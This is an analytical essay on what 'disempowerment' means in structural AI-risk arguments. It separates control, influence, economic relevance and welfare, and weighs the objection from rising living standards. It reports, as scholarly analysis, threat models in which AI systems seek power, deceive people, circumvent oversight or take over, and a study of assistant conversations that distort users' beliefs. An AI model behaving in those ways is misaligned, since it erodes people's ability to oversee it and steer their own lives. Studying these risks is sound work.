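# What "disempowerment" means in structural arguments about AI risk, and whether rising living standards answer them

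## Structural AI risk and the objection from rising living standards

In structural arguments about AI risk, the danger comes from the incentives and interactions of many people, firms, governments and AI systems, and doesn't depend on any single misuse, accident or plot. In the best-known of these arguments, the harm is the disempowerment of humanity: companies hand work and decisions to AI systems because their rivals do, governments follow, and eventually people no longer steer their societies, although nobody seized power from them.

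In structural arguments about AI risk, "disempowerment" can mean that people lose control of AI systems, that they lose influence over what happens, that firms and states stop needing them, or that their lives get worse. The most common reply to these arguments is that machines have taken over human work for two centuries and people have become much richer. That reply is about how well people live, so whether it answers an argument depends on which loss the argument is about.

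### Accidents, misuse and structure

The structural label comes from a short essay on AI policy, *Thinking About Risks From AI*, in which Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that discussion of AI had settled into two categories. "Misuse" covers people who use AI unethically or maliciously, for instance to make deepfakes or to guide a drone carrying explosives. "Accident" covers systems that behave in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. They objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, and so to remedies aimed at the culprit or the faulty machine.

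Their example is the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent reading, Europe's railways helped to cause the war because interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Most of those states were acting defensively and in great uncertainty. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but if they did contribute to the war, they did so while running as designed and without anyone misusing them.

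A more recent case shows how structural pressures can contribute to an apparent accident. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive system would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same commercial and career pressures.

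Zwetsloot and Dafoe identify structural risks by asking whether better behavior by one agent, such as a malicious user or a careless engineer, would alone have made the harm much less likely. If so, "misuse" or "accident" describes the case well enough. In many situations, though, the level of risk would hardly change. They compare these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

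Google DeepMind's safety researchers, who now include Dafoe, use a more precise version of the same test. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) divide AI risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work.) They define structural risks as harms that arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. They add that the four areas overlap and that many real scenarios will involve more than one. They leave structural risks out of the paper's scope because these often call for new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is poorly placed to supply.

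"Alignment" also has several meanings. The narrow one that matters here is intent alignment, a term associated with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. An AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its developer or user wants. Such a system can still misunderstand an instruction or do a job badly, and it can work faithfully for someone whose aims are bad for everybody else.

DeepMind's test changes one system at a time, so a harm can count as structural even if it would vanish were every AI system intent-aligned. The structural arguments differ on whether aligning every system would eliminate the harms they describe.

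There is little direct evidence so far of structural harm from AI. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools built for AI agents, describes how such harm might arise. Agents that replace human operators act faster, behave in more correlated ways because their training is similar, and leave people out of the process. The study calls these risks mostly theoretical as of March 2026. The arguments examined here are therefore largely forecasts, and their strength depends on their reasoning about incentives.

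### The contrast with takeover

In *What failure looks like*, a blog post from March 2019, Christiano says he thinks failure will probably not match the familiar picture of AI catastrophe, in which a single powerful, malicious AI takes its creators by surprise and quickly gains a decisive advantage over the rest of humanity. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes a similar picture of one nearly omnipotent AI escaping from a laboratory. He objects that it assumes an almost overnight jump in ability, with no other capable AI agents already in circulation. He expects many agents, because armies, companies and private users will all want different ones.

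Many researchers still think the main danger comes from the AI system itself. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field. The institute argues that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at everything, will very likely pursue goals, and that these will very likely be the wrong ones. It expects human extinction if researchers build such a system with anything like today's understanding. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) collects several related threat models, including Ajeya Cotra's claim that the most straightforward way of developing advanced AI will probably end in a loss of control unless specific countermeasures are taken.

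Assessing a takeover scenario requires knowing what the AI system would pursue and whether it could win, while assessing a structural one requires knowing why a great many actors would keep making the same choice and why those who refused would not change the result.

A scenario's speed and violence are poor guides to which kind it is. Christiano's post describes a gradual decline that could end suddenly, with automated systems failing one after another and people losing control altogether. One early commenter complained that the wording misled readers, including a journalist at Vox, into imagining a failure without robot armies, when AI systems in the post's scenarios could well end up commanding the world's military force. In the same discussion, Christiano defended the undramatic telling as a way to isolate the disagreement. Some people reject AI risk because they doubt that progress will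 be very fast, or that a war will break out at the wrong moment. A "business as usual" story lets them see whether they still object when those aggravating factors are removed.

Official documents now allow for both sudden and gradual loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss-of-control scenarios as ones in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it, which fits either case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adopts nearly the same definition and explicitly adds a gradual route, in which AI systems gain more economic, cultural and governmental influence. It also acknowledges that assessing such risks still relies much more on prediction than on empirical science.

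### Three structural arguments

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that even incremental progress in AI could leave people unable to steer their economies, cultures and states. On this account, these systems have served people fairly well largely because they needed human labour and thought, and AI could remove that need. People could lose control even if AI systems never sought power in a coordinated way.

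Christiano argues that machine learning makes it ever easier to hit measurable targets, such as lower reported crime, that only stand in for what people care about. He also argues that training may produce patterns of behaviour that tend to expand their own influence. These patterns would pass the tests set for them, because performing well is a good way to gain influence.

Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection because they differ, new ones resemble their predecessors, and some spread more than others. Competition between corporations and between militaries would then favour systems that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power. If such systems were also more intelligent than people, humanity could lose control of its future.

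These arguments differ in how much they depend on a failure of intent alignment. Christiano presents his two problems as the most important ones *if* the world fails to solve intent alignment. Kulveit and colleagues say that methods of aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are not sufficient. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in August 2025 that AI systems could faithfully follow their operators' goals and competitive pressures could still carry humanity to a future it does not control. Hendrycks's position is between the two. He thinks some developers may build AI that cares about people, but others will build AI that does not, and he expects the second group's systems to outcompete the first's.

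### Existential catastrophe

Kulveit and colleagues say that the outcome they describe would be an existential catastrophe, a term that is common in the wider debate and covers more than extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), defined an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or "the permanent and drastic destruction of ...". Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), shortened this by defining an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Joe Carlsmith takes his definition from Ord in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which examines the case for expecting such a catastrophe from AI systems that seek power.

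On these definitions, extinction is only one way to destroy humanity's potential. A world in which billions of people live on but can never again decide where their civilisation goes might also count as destroying it. Whether it does depends on what one thinks humanity's potential is, and in particular on whether a good future has to be one that people shape themselves.

Public discussion tends to blur the distinction. Insiders often give their estimates as "p(doom)", a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people who use the term mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, where doom means the destruction of much of what humanity values. Showing that people will survive would not refute that estimate.

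### The objection from living standards

The simplest form of the objection appeals to history. Machines have displaced workers for two centuries, and people have grown much richer over the same period. Some of those who lost their trades suffered badly, but others found new work, goods became cheaper, and average incomes rose to levels that few people in 1820 would have expected. Predictions that machinery would impoverish humanity have been wrong so far, and those who make this objection see no reason to think AI will be different.

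The historical record behind the objection is strong. Shah and colleagues draw on it when they set out the benefits of AGI, citing the computer scientist Stuart Russell's suggestion that AGI could raise living standards everywhere to a level considered respectable in a developed country. That would take a tenfold increase in GDP, similar to the world's gains between 1820 and 2010. They also note that GDP per person correlates with life expectancy, literacy and reported life satisfaction. They offer all this as a reason for building AGI with suitable precautions, not as a reply to worries about disempowerment, though it is the kind of evidence such a reply needs. AI's effect on the labour market is less settled. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some economists expect new jobs to offset the ones AI destroys, while others think widespread automation could significantly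 reduce employment and wages.

Proponents of the structural arguments know the objection well. Kulveit and colleagues raise it near the start of their summary, asking, "Hasn't technological disruption usually improved aggregate human welfare?" They answer that earlier technology left economies and states dependent on human participation, and that AI may not. In the sentence just before the question, they concede that a gradual loss of control over civilisation might sound implausible. Even as they state it, then, the objection shifts the subject from control to welfare.

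Press coverage also shifts between different senses of disempowerment. On October 19, 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* introduced gradual disempowerment to a general audience, beginning with the new digital assistants from Meta, Google and OpenAI and citing a researcher who calls the matter "a civilization-scale problem". A day later, the technology site Futurism retold the story in Landymore's (2026) *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, which quotes Jay Chooi, who runs a company that evaluates robots in the workplace and whose top worry is gradual disempowerment. The article also relays Kulveit's point that disempowerment does not require a deliberate power grab by AI systems. But its examples include robots taking people's jobs, students who let a chatbot do their thinking, and hikers stranded on a mountain after following an AI's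 plan. These are different kinds of loss, and one can happen without another, since a worker who loses a job can still vote and a student who stops thinking hard can still find a well-paid job. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, an introduction from a careers-advice charity, calls the problem potentially very important and reports that specialists disagree about how serious it is.

Rising living standards do not seem to rule out a loss of influence. People may grow richer while having less and less say, as the subjects of a prosperous autocracy sometimes do, and Christiano expects something of the sort: "People really will be getting richer for a while." But the objection might still bear on the structural arguments. Wealth may bring influence, and Shah and colleagues suggest that highly capable AI could strengthen human agency by giving people more choices. The structural arguments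 also include predictions about welfare. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people who lose enough influence may become unable even to sustain themselves, and two centuries of rising living standards are at least relevant to whether that will happen.

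## Control, influence, economic relevance and welfare told apart

A person can lose any one of control, influence, economic relevance and welfare while keeping the other three.

### Four definitions

Control is the ability to make a system do what one chooses, and to stop or correct it. Drivers control their cars in this sense, and an operator controls an AI system that follows instructions and shuts down on request. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models similarly defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies safety engineering methods to the subject.

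Other writers use the term differently. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed definitions from across the AI literature and found that they differ in several ways and could cover quite different outcomes. One difference is whether the AI system resists. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* separates active loss of control, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight, from passive loss, in which people hand over important decisions because of competition or trust in the systems. After a passive loss, people may feel unable to turn the systems off even though the off switch still works.

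A person has influence over what happens when their own choices make a difference to it. Influence comes in degrees, and people can share it. A voter among millions has a little influence over an election but no control over it. A conscript who carries shells to the front makes a causal difference to the battle, but he has no influence over it if the army would get its shells there whatever he wanted.

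Anyone who controls a system also influences it, but they may still lack influence over a larger one. This matters for AI because people might each control the AI systems they use and still have no influence over how those systems together change their society.

Economic relevance means that firms or states need a person's labour, taxes or service. It depends on what they could use instead, so a translator whose skills have not changed can lose it as soon as a cheaper substitute appears.

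Welfare is how well a person's life goes. Living standards cover part of it, such as income, food, housing and medical care, but leave out much that people care about, such as friendship.

Some scholars define power in terms much closer to welfare. In *On power and empowerment*, the social psychologist Felicia Pratto (2015) objects to theories that treat power as a relation between two parties. She asks whether she has more power than Montezuma, the Aztec ruler, who could hire an army and owned far more gold but could not fly in aeroplanes or listen to Mozart, as she can. Relational theories cannot compare them because they have no relationship. Pratto proposes that people are empowered when they can fulfil their goals, which depends both on their own capacities and on what their surroundings allow. She considers survival the most basic goal, so she measures power by well-being.

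Under Pratto's definition, rising living standards would almost automatically count as rising power, and anyone who warned that humanity was getting richer while losing power would come close to contradicting themselves. Pratto wanted psychologists to study destitute people, for whom lacking power and lacking food go together. Her definition suits that purpose, but applying it to AI would settle the dispute in the skeptics' favour before anyone had looked at the evidence.

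A related difficulty is that a broad definition of control can cover much of what influence covers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, provided the goals are not a foregone conclusion, so nobody controls the sunrise. The paper points out that much of the literature is about losing control of AI systems, and often implies that people would then lose the ability to shape the world as they wish, without explaining how one leads to the other. People might also lose that ability without any AI system gaining it. If AI-generated fake evidence overwhelmed the courts, litigants and judges would lose control of justice without anyone else gaining it.

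### Five cases

A retired woman living on a secure pension has lost her economic relevance, since no employer needs her and the state pays her more than it collects from her. She still runs her own household, votes, and lives comfortably. The example is limited because her pension comes out of what other people produce, and the politicians who protect it answer to voters who mostly still work. One person can safely stop being needed in a society that needs most of the others, but it is much less clear whether everybody could do so at once.

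A constitutional monarch still has the formal authority to sign every law, but cannot in practice refuse one, and so has lost control of the government. The monarch keeps some influence, because ministers may listen to private advice and occasionally act on it. The state also still needs someone to perform the office, and the monarch lives comfortably. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a more severe version of this for humanity as a whole. As people delegate more decisions, their formal authority could persist while their effective influence disappears.

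In a dictatorship, one engineer knows how to keep the country's largest power station running. The regime needs her and pays her well, and she has full control of the plant's machinery. But she has no say over who governs or what the electricity is for, and if she stopped work to bargain, the police would threaten her family. Stalin's Soviet Union had a similar arrangement, in which arrested aircraft designers kept designing bombers in prison bureaus, though they lived much worse than the engineer does.

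Being needed can give a person influence, but only to the extent that she can refuse, and a state that can compel her has less reason to listen. Most workers are also less secure than the engineer. Pratto observes that a boss can often replace any particular employee, while an employee who needs something from the boss cannot get it from just any boss. Workers whom a firm needs only as a group have to act together to get anything from it.

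People's welfare can collapse while they keep their control, influence and economic relevance. Citizens of a democracy who have voted to resist an invader may be short of food and living in cold houses, and many may have lost relatives. But they still direct their government and army, and both depend on their work and military service.

The last case is a rich man's adult ward. Trustees provide him with good food, an excellent doctor and pleasant company, but nobody needs his work or asks what he wants. Chin and colleagues would deny that he controls even his dinner, since it arrives whatever he does. Pratto finds it hard to say who has more power in a similar relationship, between a wholly dependent person and a committed carer, because the carer has all the resources but the dependent person's goals come first. Separating influence from welfare makes this less puzzling. The trustees spend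 their days meeting the ward's needs, but his choices have no effect, and he will live well for as long as the trustees remain kind.

| Case | Control | Influence | Economic relevance | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired woman on a secure pension | Yes, of her own affairs | Yes, as a voter | No | Yes |
| Constitutional monarch | No, not of the government | Some | Yes, through the office | Yes |
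| Indispensable engineer in a dictatorship | Yes, of the plant | No, not over the country | Yes | Yes |
| Citizens resisting an invader | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Well-kept ward | No | No | No | Yes |

The entries would change for different systems. The engineer does not control the regime, for example, and the monarch may have full control of a car. "Losing control" therefore means little unless it is clear what people are losing control of.

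### Whose loss, and how to measure it

The cases concern individuals and small groups, whereas arguments about AI usually concern "humanity", which can mean each person, most people or the species as a whole. If a few executives used AI to run the world as they pleased, most people would lose nearly all their influence, but the species would not, because human beings would still be deciding what happens. Sienicki and Sienicki represent effective human agency by a number between 0, for no meaningful agency, and 1, for strong influence. They acknowledge that the number does not show how people share that influence, so a high value could describe a flourishing democracy or a very capable tyrant. Chin and colleagues likewise say that control always depends on who has it and at what level.

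Influence can also be an absolute amount or a share. The world had roughly one billion people in 1820 and has about eight billion now, so an equal share of influence over the world has shrunk to an eighth of what it was. Hardly anyone would call this disempowerment, because an ordinary person today can do far more than an ordinary person could then. For an AI case, imagine that the total capacity to shape events grows a hundredfold, and the human share of it falls from all of it to a tenth. People would then have ten times as much capacity as before and a tenth of the share. (Kulveit and co-authors' pair of terms, relative and absolute disempowerment, concerns a neighbouring contrast, between people who grow richer while their share of influence shrinks and people who may be unable to meet basic needs.)

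Whether the amount of power people have matters more than their share of it depends on whether the parties want incompatible things. A person who wants to cure a disease or cross an ocean needs enough power to do it, and it makes little difference if somebody else has more. But when two parties want the same river for different purposes, or different laws for the same country, the one with the larger share of power usually wins, even if the other has far more power than it once did. A falling human share is therefore most worrying if AI systems, or the organisations that run them, come to pursue goals that conflict with what people want.

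### Would it happen if everyone chose it?

One proposal is that humanity has control if whatever it unanimously chose would happen. This definition needs to be narrowed, since a unanimous wish would not stop an earthquake, but it works well enough for things people have built. For example, if everyone wanted a certain data centre switched off, somebody would switch it off.

Weaker versions already fail. If most citizens of a liberal democracy want a company to shut the data centre down, they cannot reliably make it do so, because courts will protect the company's property rights and contracts. A large supermajority would have a better chance, particularly if it cared a great deal and its representatives in parliament agreed, because parliament could pass a law. But it could not act quickly, and it might fail if the minority included most of the country's powerful people.

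Majorities fall short largely because of how people have divided power among themselves, sometimes deliberately, to protect minorities from majorities. So it doesn't follow that people have no control to lose to AI, as a skeptic could conclude. The unanimous version leaves that division out, and humanity passes it almost trivially today because the company's directors, guards and technicians are all human and so belong to the unanimous group. If machines did the guarding and maintenance and no longer took orders from anyone, human unanimity would not be enough, so AI could take away the control that the proposal describes.

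However, the test detects a loss of control very late. Humanity would pass it under a world dictator, because the dictator is human and would have to join in the unanimous choice. It would also pass if people could in principle switch off the systems that fed them but would starve if they did. Eight billion people never all agree, so what they could do if they agreed reveals little about how the world is run. Failing the test would show that humanity had lost control of the system in question, but humanity could pass even if most people had no say at all.

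### Bales on power and disempowerment

The most careful philosophical treatment of "disempowerment" is Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024). Bales assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI systems actively seize a great deal of power, and asks whether humans would lose power as a result. Although he writes about takeover, his distinctions apply just as well to gradual change.

Bales distinguishes power-over, roughly the ability to get others to do things they would not otherwise do, from power-to, the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions. Power over people disempowers them when it is illegitimate. In an example Bales borrows, an honourable basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but does not disempower the players, because the coach acts with their consent and for the sake of their skills and careers. Bales stays mostly neutral on what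 makes power illegitimate, but suggests that it matters whether those who hold it could use it against the interests of the people under it.

Bales derives three forms of disempowerment from these notions. In domination, AI systems have illegitimate power over humans. This power can be understood as an ability that may never be used, but Bales concentrates on cases in which AI systems exercise it. In incapacitation, AI systems undermine people's power to build flourishing lives for themselves, for instance by depriving them of food, shelter or social connections. In disenfranchisement, humanity as a whole loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. A human dictator who made all the decisions would not disenfranchise humanity in this sense, because a human would still be making them.

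He then shows that one argument for human disempowerment is invalid because "power" changes its meaning between the premises. The argument is that whenever one party gains power, another loses it; AI systems will gain power; therefore humans will lose it. The first premise holds for power-over, since nobody can dominate without someone to dominate, but it fails for power-to. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer gains wealth, and with it the power to do many things, and the patients gain power-to because they are healthier. But the usual reason for accepting the second premise is about power-to. Theorists expect AI systems to seek power because money, technology and other resources are useful for achieving almost any goal, which is a claim about what a system can accomplish rather than whom it can command.

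Bales shows what it would take to repair the argument. AI systems might seek power over humans as a means, either to use human labour or to stop humans from interfering. They would need capabilities in what he calls a Goldilocks zone, strong enough to overpower people but not so strong that human labour was worthless to them and human resistance harmless. Force would also have to serve them better than trade, which is far from certain, because attacking people would risk retaliation from humans and any AI systems they controlled.

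Another way to repair the argument does not depend on such a balance. AI systems might take resources that people need as they acquire power-to, or they might use their power to reshape the world in ways that are bad for people. Bales thinks this is most likely if some systems have what he calls broadly scoped goals. These goals extend over long periods and large scales, and more resources always help to achieve them. He considers the existing arguments for these assumptions speculative and leaves the question open.

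Whether "power" means an amount or a share affects his diagnosis. If it means a share of all influence, the first premise is true by arithmetic, because a larger share for AI systems leaves a smaller one for everybody else. The argument becomes valid, but it proves less, because a smaller share of a much larger total may leave people able to do everything they could do before. Anyone who argues from shares still has to explain why the smaller share would be bad.

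Bales's terms fit the four notions only loosely. Disenfranchisement is the closest match because it is a loss of influence, but only by the species. In a footnote, Bales describes how AI systems might indirectly shape civilisation by shaping people's beliefs and preferences. He says this is not disenfranchisement, though it raises similar issues. The case is also awkward for the notion of influence, because people's choices would still make a difference even though AI systems had shaped them.

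Incapacitation comes closest to a loss of welfare, but it concerns the capacity to build a good life, not whether one has a good life. The well-kept ward has a comfortable life that he could not have built or changed. Domination overlaps with loss of control, but people can also lose control of an economy that nobody is steering, and then no one dominates them. If domination means the mere ability to interfere, a master who never interfered would still dominate his subjects, even if they kept all four things in the table. Unlike "control" and "influence", the word "domination" also carries a moral judgment. Whether domination is wrong in itself, apart from its effects, is a question about harm.

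None of Bales's three terms corresponds to economic relevance, but it matters to his argument about how AI systems would treat people. A system that can use human labour has a motive to control people, while one that gets nothing from them has one less reason to avoid harming them. Psychologists who work with interdependence theory, which Pratto criticises, take a more favourable view of being needed. They hold that one party has power over another to the extent that the second needs something from the first and cannot get it elsewhere. Whether the theory describes workers in an automated economy is an empirical question.

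Near the end of his paper, Bales gives an example that separates humanity's influence as a species from its welfare and resources. Humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources and runs a flourishing society there, while AI systems control the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. People have lost nothing they now possess, but Bales counts them as largely disenfranchised because they have no say in the overall course of civilisation. He concedes that some would refuse to call this disempowerment, and he leaves the choice of word somewhat open because it is hard to separate from whether the outcome is bad.

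Bales also sets human extinction aside, whereas Dung, in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, gives it as an example of permanent disempowerment. The wider usage is natural, since people who are dead have no influence. But extinction removes all four goods at once, so it can't help identify which one an argument is about.

### Disempowerment in a conversation

A separate body of research uses "disempowerment" for something that happens to an individual AI user. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. It measures a different kind of disempowerment from the one *Gradual Disempowerment* predicted, although two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, co-wrote both papers.

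It measures "situational disempowerment", the extent to which people's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not accord with their values. A conversation could disempower a user by confirming a delusion, by telling them whether their partner is a bad person, or by scripting a message that they send and later regret. Losing a skill does not count unless the person needed it to see clearly or to act on their values, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is no less empowered. Deferring to someone else does not in itself count either.

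The researchers could see only transcripts, so they mostly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation could distort beliefs, values or actions. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from none to severe. In a check, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings fell within one level of the human rating. Anthropic puts the rate of severe potential at about 1 conversation in 1,300 for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Mild cases were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

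Some conversations showed signs that the harm had actually occurred. Signs of distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of distorted action, such as a user regretting having sent a message that Claude had drafted, in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because users who come to regret something may never return to say so. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got more approval than average. Such conversations became more frequent in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the assistant, its users or the habit of leaving feedback had changed.

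These findings about individual people are serious, but they concern a different claim from the structural one. Sharma and colleagues write that a prisoner or a patient with a life-threatening illness can be empowered within their situation, as long as they understand it and act from their own values. By this standard, a clear-sighted subject of a dictatorship is not disempowered, despite having no political influence. A president who believes many conspiracy theories that a chatbot has endorsed is situationally disempowered but still has a great deal of influence.

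Sharma and colleagues say that gradual disempowerment is more permanent, structural and pervasive than what they measured, but they suggest a possible link. People may compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with fully autonomous AI. If the humans on those teams are situationally disempowered, and the teams win anyway because they are more efficient, an increasing amount of important work may stop reflecting human values. The conversation data do not test this conjecture. Even a rate of zero would give little reassurance about the structural risk, because assistants that never misled anyone could still replace their users at work.

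*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers another measure for individuals, defined mathematically. It is what a person could have attained without an AI adviser minus what they can expect to attain while taking its advice, both judged by the goals they had at the start. A positive result counts as disempowerment. The paper models people whose goals stay the same while their ability to achieve those goals without relying on the adviser declines. The measure is close to Bales's incapacitation and, like the Claude study, does not assess whether humanity as a whole still has a say.

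### The removal test

Each of these losses can play different roles in an argument. A loss may be a cause, cited to explain why something else will go wrong. It may also be the loss being asserted, a later effect expected to follow from that loss, or an indicator, cited only as evidence that the process is under way.

We can find out by supposing that the loss does not happen and asking whether the conclusion still holds. For example, someone might make this argument about a bank. The bank has bought software that assesses loan applications, so head office no longer needs its branch managers' judgment. It will therefore stop consulting them, and they will lose their say over lending. In time, local businesses will get worse loans. The managers' shrinking bonuses show that the change has begun.

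The asserted loss is the loss of influence, because the conclusion is false if the managers keep their say. The loss of economic relevance is a cause. If head office still needs the managers' judgment, they might lose their say anyway, but the argument no longer gives any reason to believe they will. The damage to the businesses' welfare is only a later effect, since the managers will have lost their say even if the loans stay good. Bonuses are only an indicator, so rising bonuses would remove one piece of evidence that the managers' influence was shrinking but would not restore it.

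Some arguments support their conclusion in more than one way. If head office also wanted uniform lending rules for legal reasons, the managers could lose their say even though the bank still needed them, so the second cause would still support the conclusion if the first were removed. Sienicki and Sienicki ask for similar care with the pathways to catastrophe they describe, where each step needs its own argument and evidence for one step does not automatically support the rest.

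The result also depends on which conclusion one tests. The conclusion that humanity will lose its influence can still hold when every loss of welfare is removed, but the conclusion that this will be a catastrophe may not, if the loss was catastrophic only because of the suffering that followed. The conclusion that the catastrophe is existential needs a further premise. Sienicki and Sienicki require that no realistic way of restoring human influence remains, so temporary delegation, or even a long interruption, would not qualify.

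A later effect of losing control can still be evidence of whether control was lost. If an argument implies that bad loans will follow within a year of the bank's managers losing their say, ten years of good loans are a reason to think the managers never lost it. If the argument predicts bad loans only after thirty years, or only once the bank has closed its last branch, ten years of good loans are very little evidence that the managers kept their say.

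## The gradual disempowerment argument, premise by premise

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., January 2025) bases its argument on six claims, which do not all concern the same kind of loss.

| Claim | What the claim concerns |
|---|---|
| 1. People take part in large systems, such as economies and governments, that broadly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees that they will. | How far people get what they want, which overlaps with welfare |
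| 2. The systems do this because people steer them, for instance by voting and buying, and because they rely on human labour and thought. | Influence and economic relevance |
| 3. If they come to rely less on human labour and thought, people will be less able to keep them aligned, and outcomes may drift away from what people want. | Loss of economic relevance, as a cause of lost influence and unmet wants |
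| 4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. | Welfare and unmet wants |
| 5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can worsen it in the others. | The influence of one system on another |
| 6. If several systems become misaligned together, people will probably end up disempowered, and in the extreme unable even to sustain themselves. | Loss of influence, with loss of welfare as a later effect |

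None of the claims requires AI systems to disobey their operators. Chin and colleagues note that the paper does not explicitly present its scenario as a loss of control of AI, although they find its idea of disempowerment similar to their own, broader notion of losing control. The sixth claim is that people lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe disempowered people as "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

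### What it means for an economy to be aligned

Kulveit and colleagues write about the alignment of economies, cultures and states as well as the intent alignment of AI systems. They consider a larger system of this kind aligned to the extent that it encourages and produces outcomes people want. An economy has no intentions, but it is aligned insofar as it supplies things like bread that people enjoy eating. They can therefore argue that aligning every AI system with its designer's intentions would not be enough. A tobacco company's AI might do exactly what the company asks and still make the economy less aligned.

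The paper's January 2025 abstract refers to systems' alignment with "human interests", but the same passage in the version for the International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), refers to "human preferences". The distinction makes no difference for a good like bread, but it can for culture. AI-made entertainment could change what people want, and a culture that fully satisfied preferences it had itself created might still be bad for people.

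80,000 Hours restates the claims in terms of interests. In its introduction, it supports the first claim by pointing to the growth of population, wealth and average lifespan, though it acknowledges in a footnote that societies also produce wars and pollution. Skeptics cite the same record against the argument. The two sides largely agree about what happened but disagree about why. The second claim is that societies served people well partly because they needed people to work, think and take part. Another century of growth would not test that explanation if firms and states still needed people throughout.

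### Explicit and implicit alignment

People align a system explicitly when they steer it on purpose, by voting out a government or buying from one firm instead of another. A system is implicitly aligned when it serves people because it needs them to function. A king who lives on his peasants' taxes and fills his army with their sons has a reason to prevent famine, even if he never consults them. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

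The argument also applies to culture. Beliefs and customs have always needed living people to hold them and pass them on, so a custom that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. The essay *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* praises this part of the argument, observing that cultural evolution has been limited to cultures that keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, and that this constraint would end once AI made human labour obsolete.

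Explicit alignment partly depends on the implicit kind. Consumers need money to influence what gets made, and most of them earn it by working. Voters can defend an election result by striking or refusing to pay taxes, but only if somebody needs their work or their taxes. Under the third claim, both kinds of alignment therefore weaken together, even if the law gives everyone as many votes as before.

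80,000 Hours describes how disempowerment could happen without anyone intending it. A financial firm adopts AI trading systems and beats its rivals, or politicians use AI advisers to win elections, and competitors copy them. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI systems and the share price collapses, because the AI strategy was better. Officials find that they no longer understand the systems running public services well enough to change them. The board in this example can still give the order, and the AI systems will still carry it out, but doing so will damage the company.

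"Implicit alignment" covers two different relationships. A dockworker whose port cannot run without him can refuse to work until it pays him more, and this gives him influence. A farmer looks after his oxen because sick oxen can't plough, but the oxen have no influence over him. Most workers and citizens have been in both positions at once. If firms and states stop needing them, they lose a means of bargaining, and so lose influence. The powerful also lose a reason to look after them, which puts their welfare at risk even if they keep all their political rights.

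Whether rising living standards answer the third claim depends on how the claim is read. If it is about the farmer's reasons for feeding his oxen, it is largely a prediction about welfare, and evidence about how well people live bears on it directly. If it is about the dockworker's bargaining power, it could be true even while people keep getting richer. Only the bargaining version leads directly to the conclusion that people lose influence.

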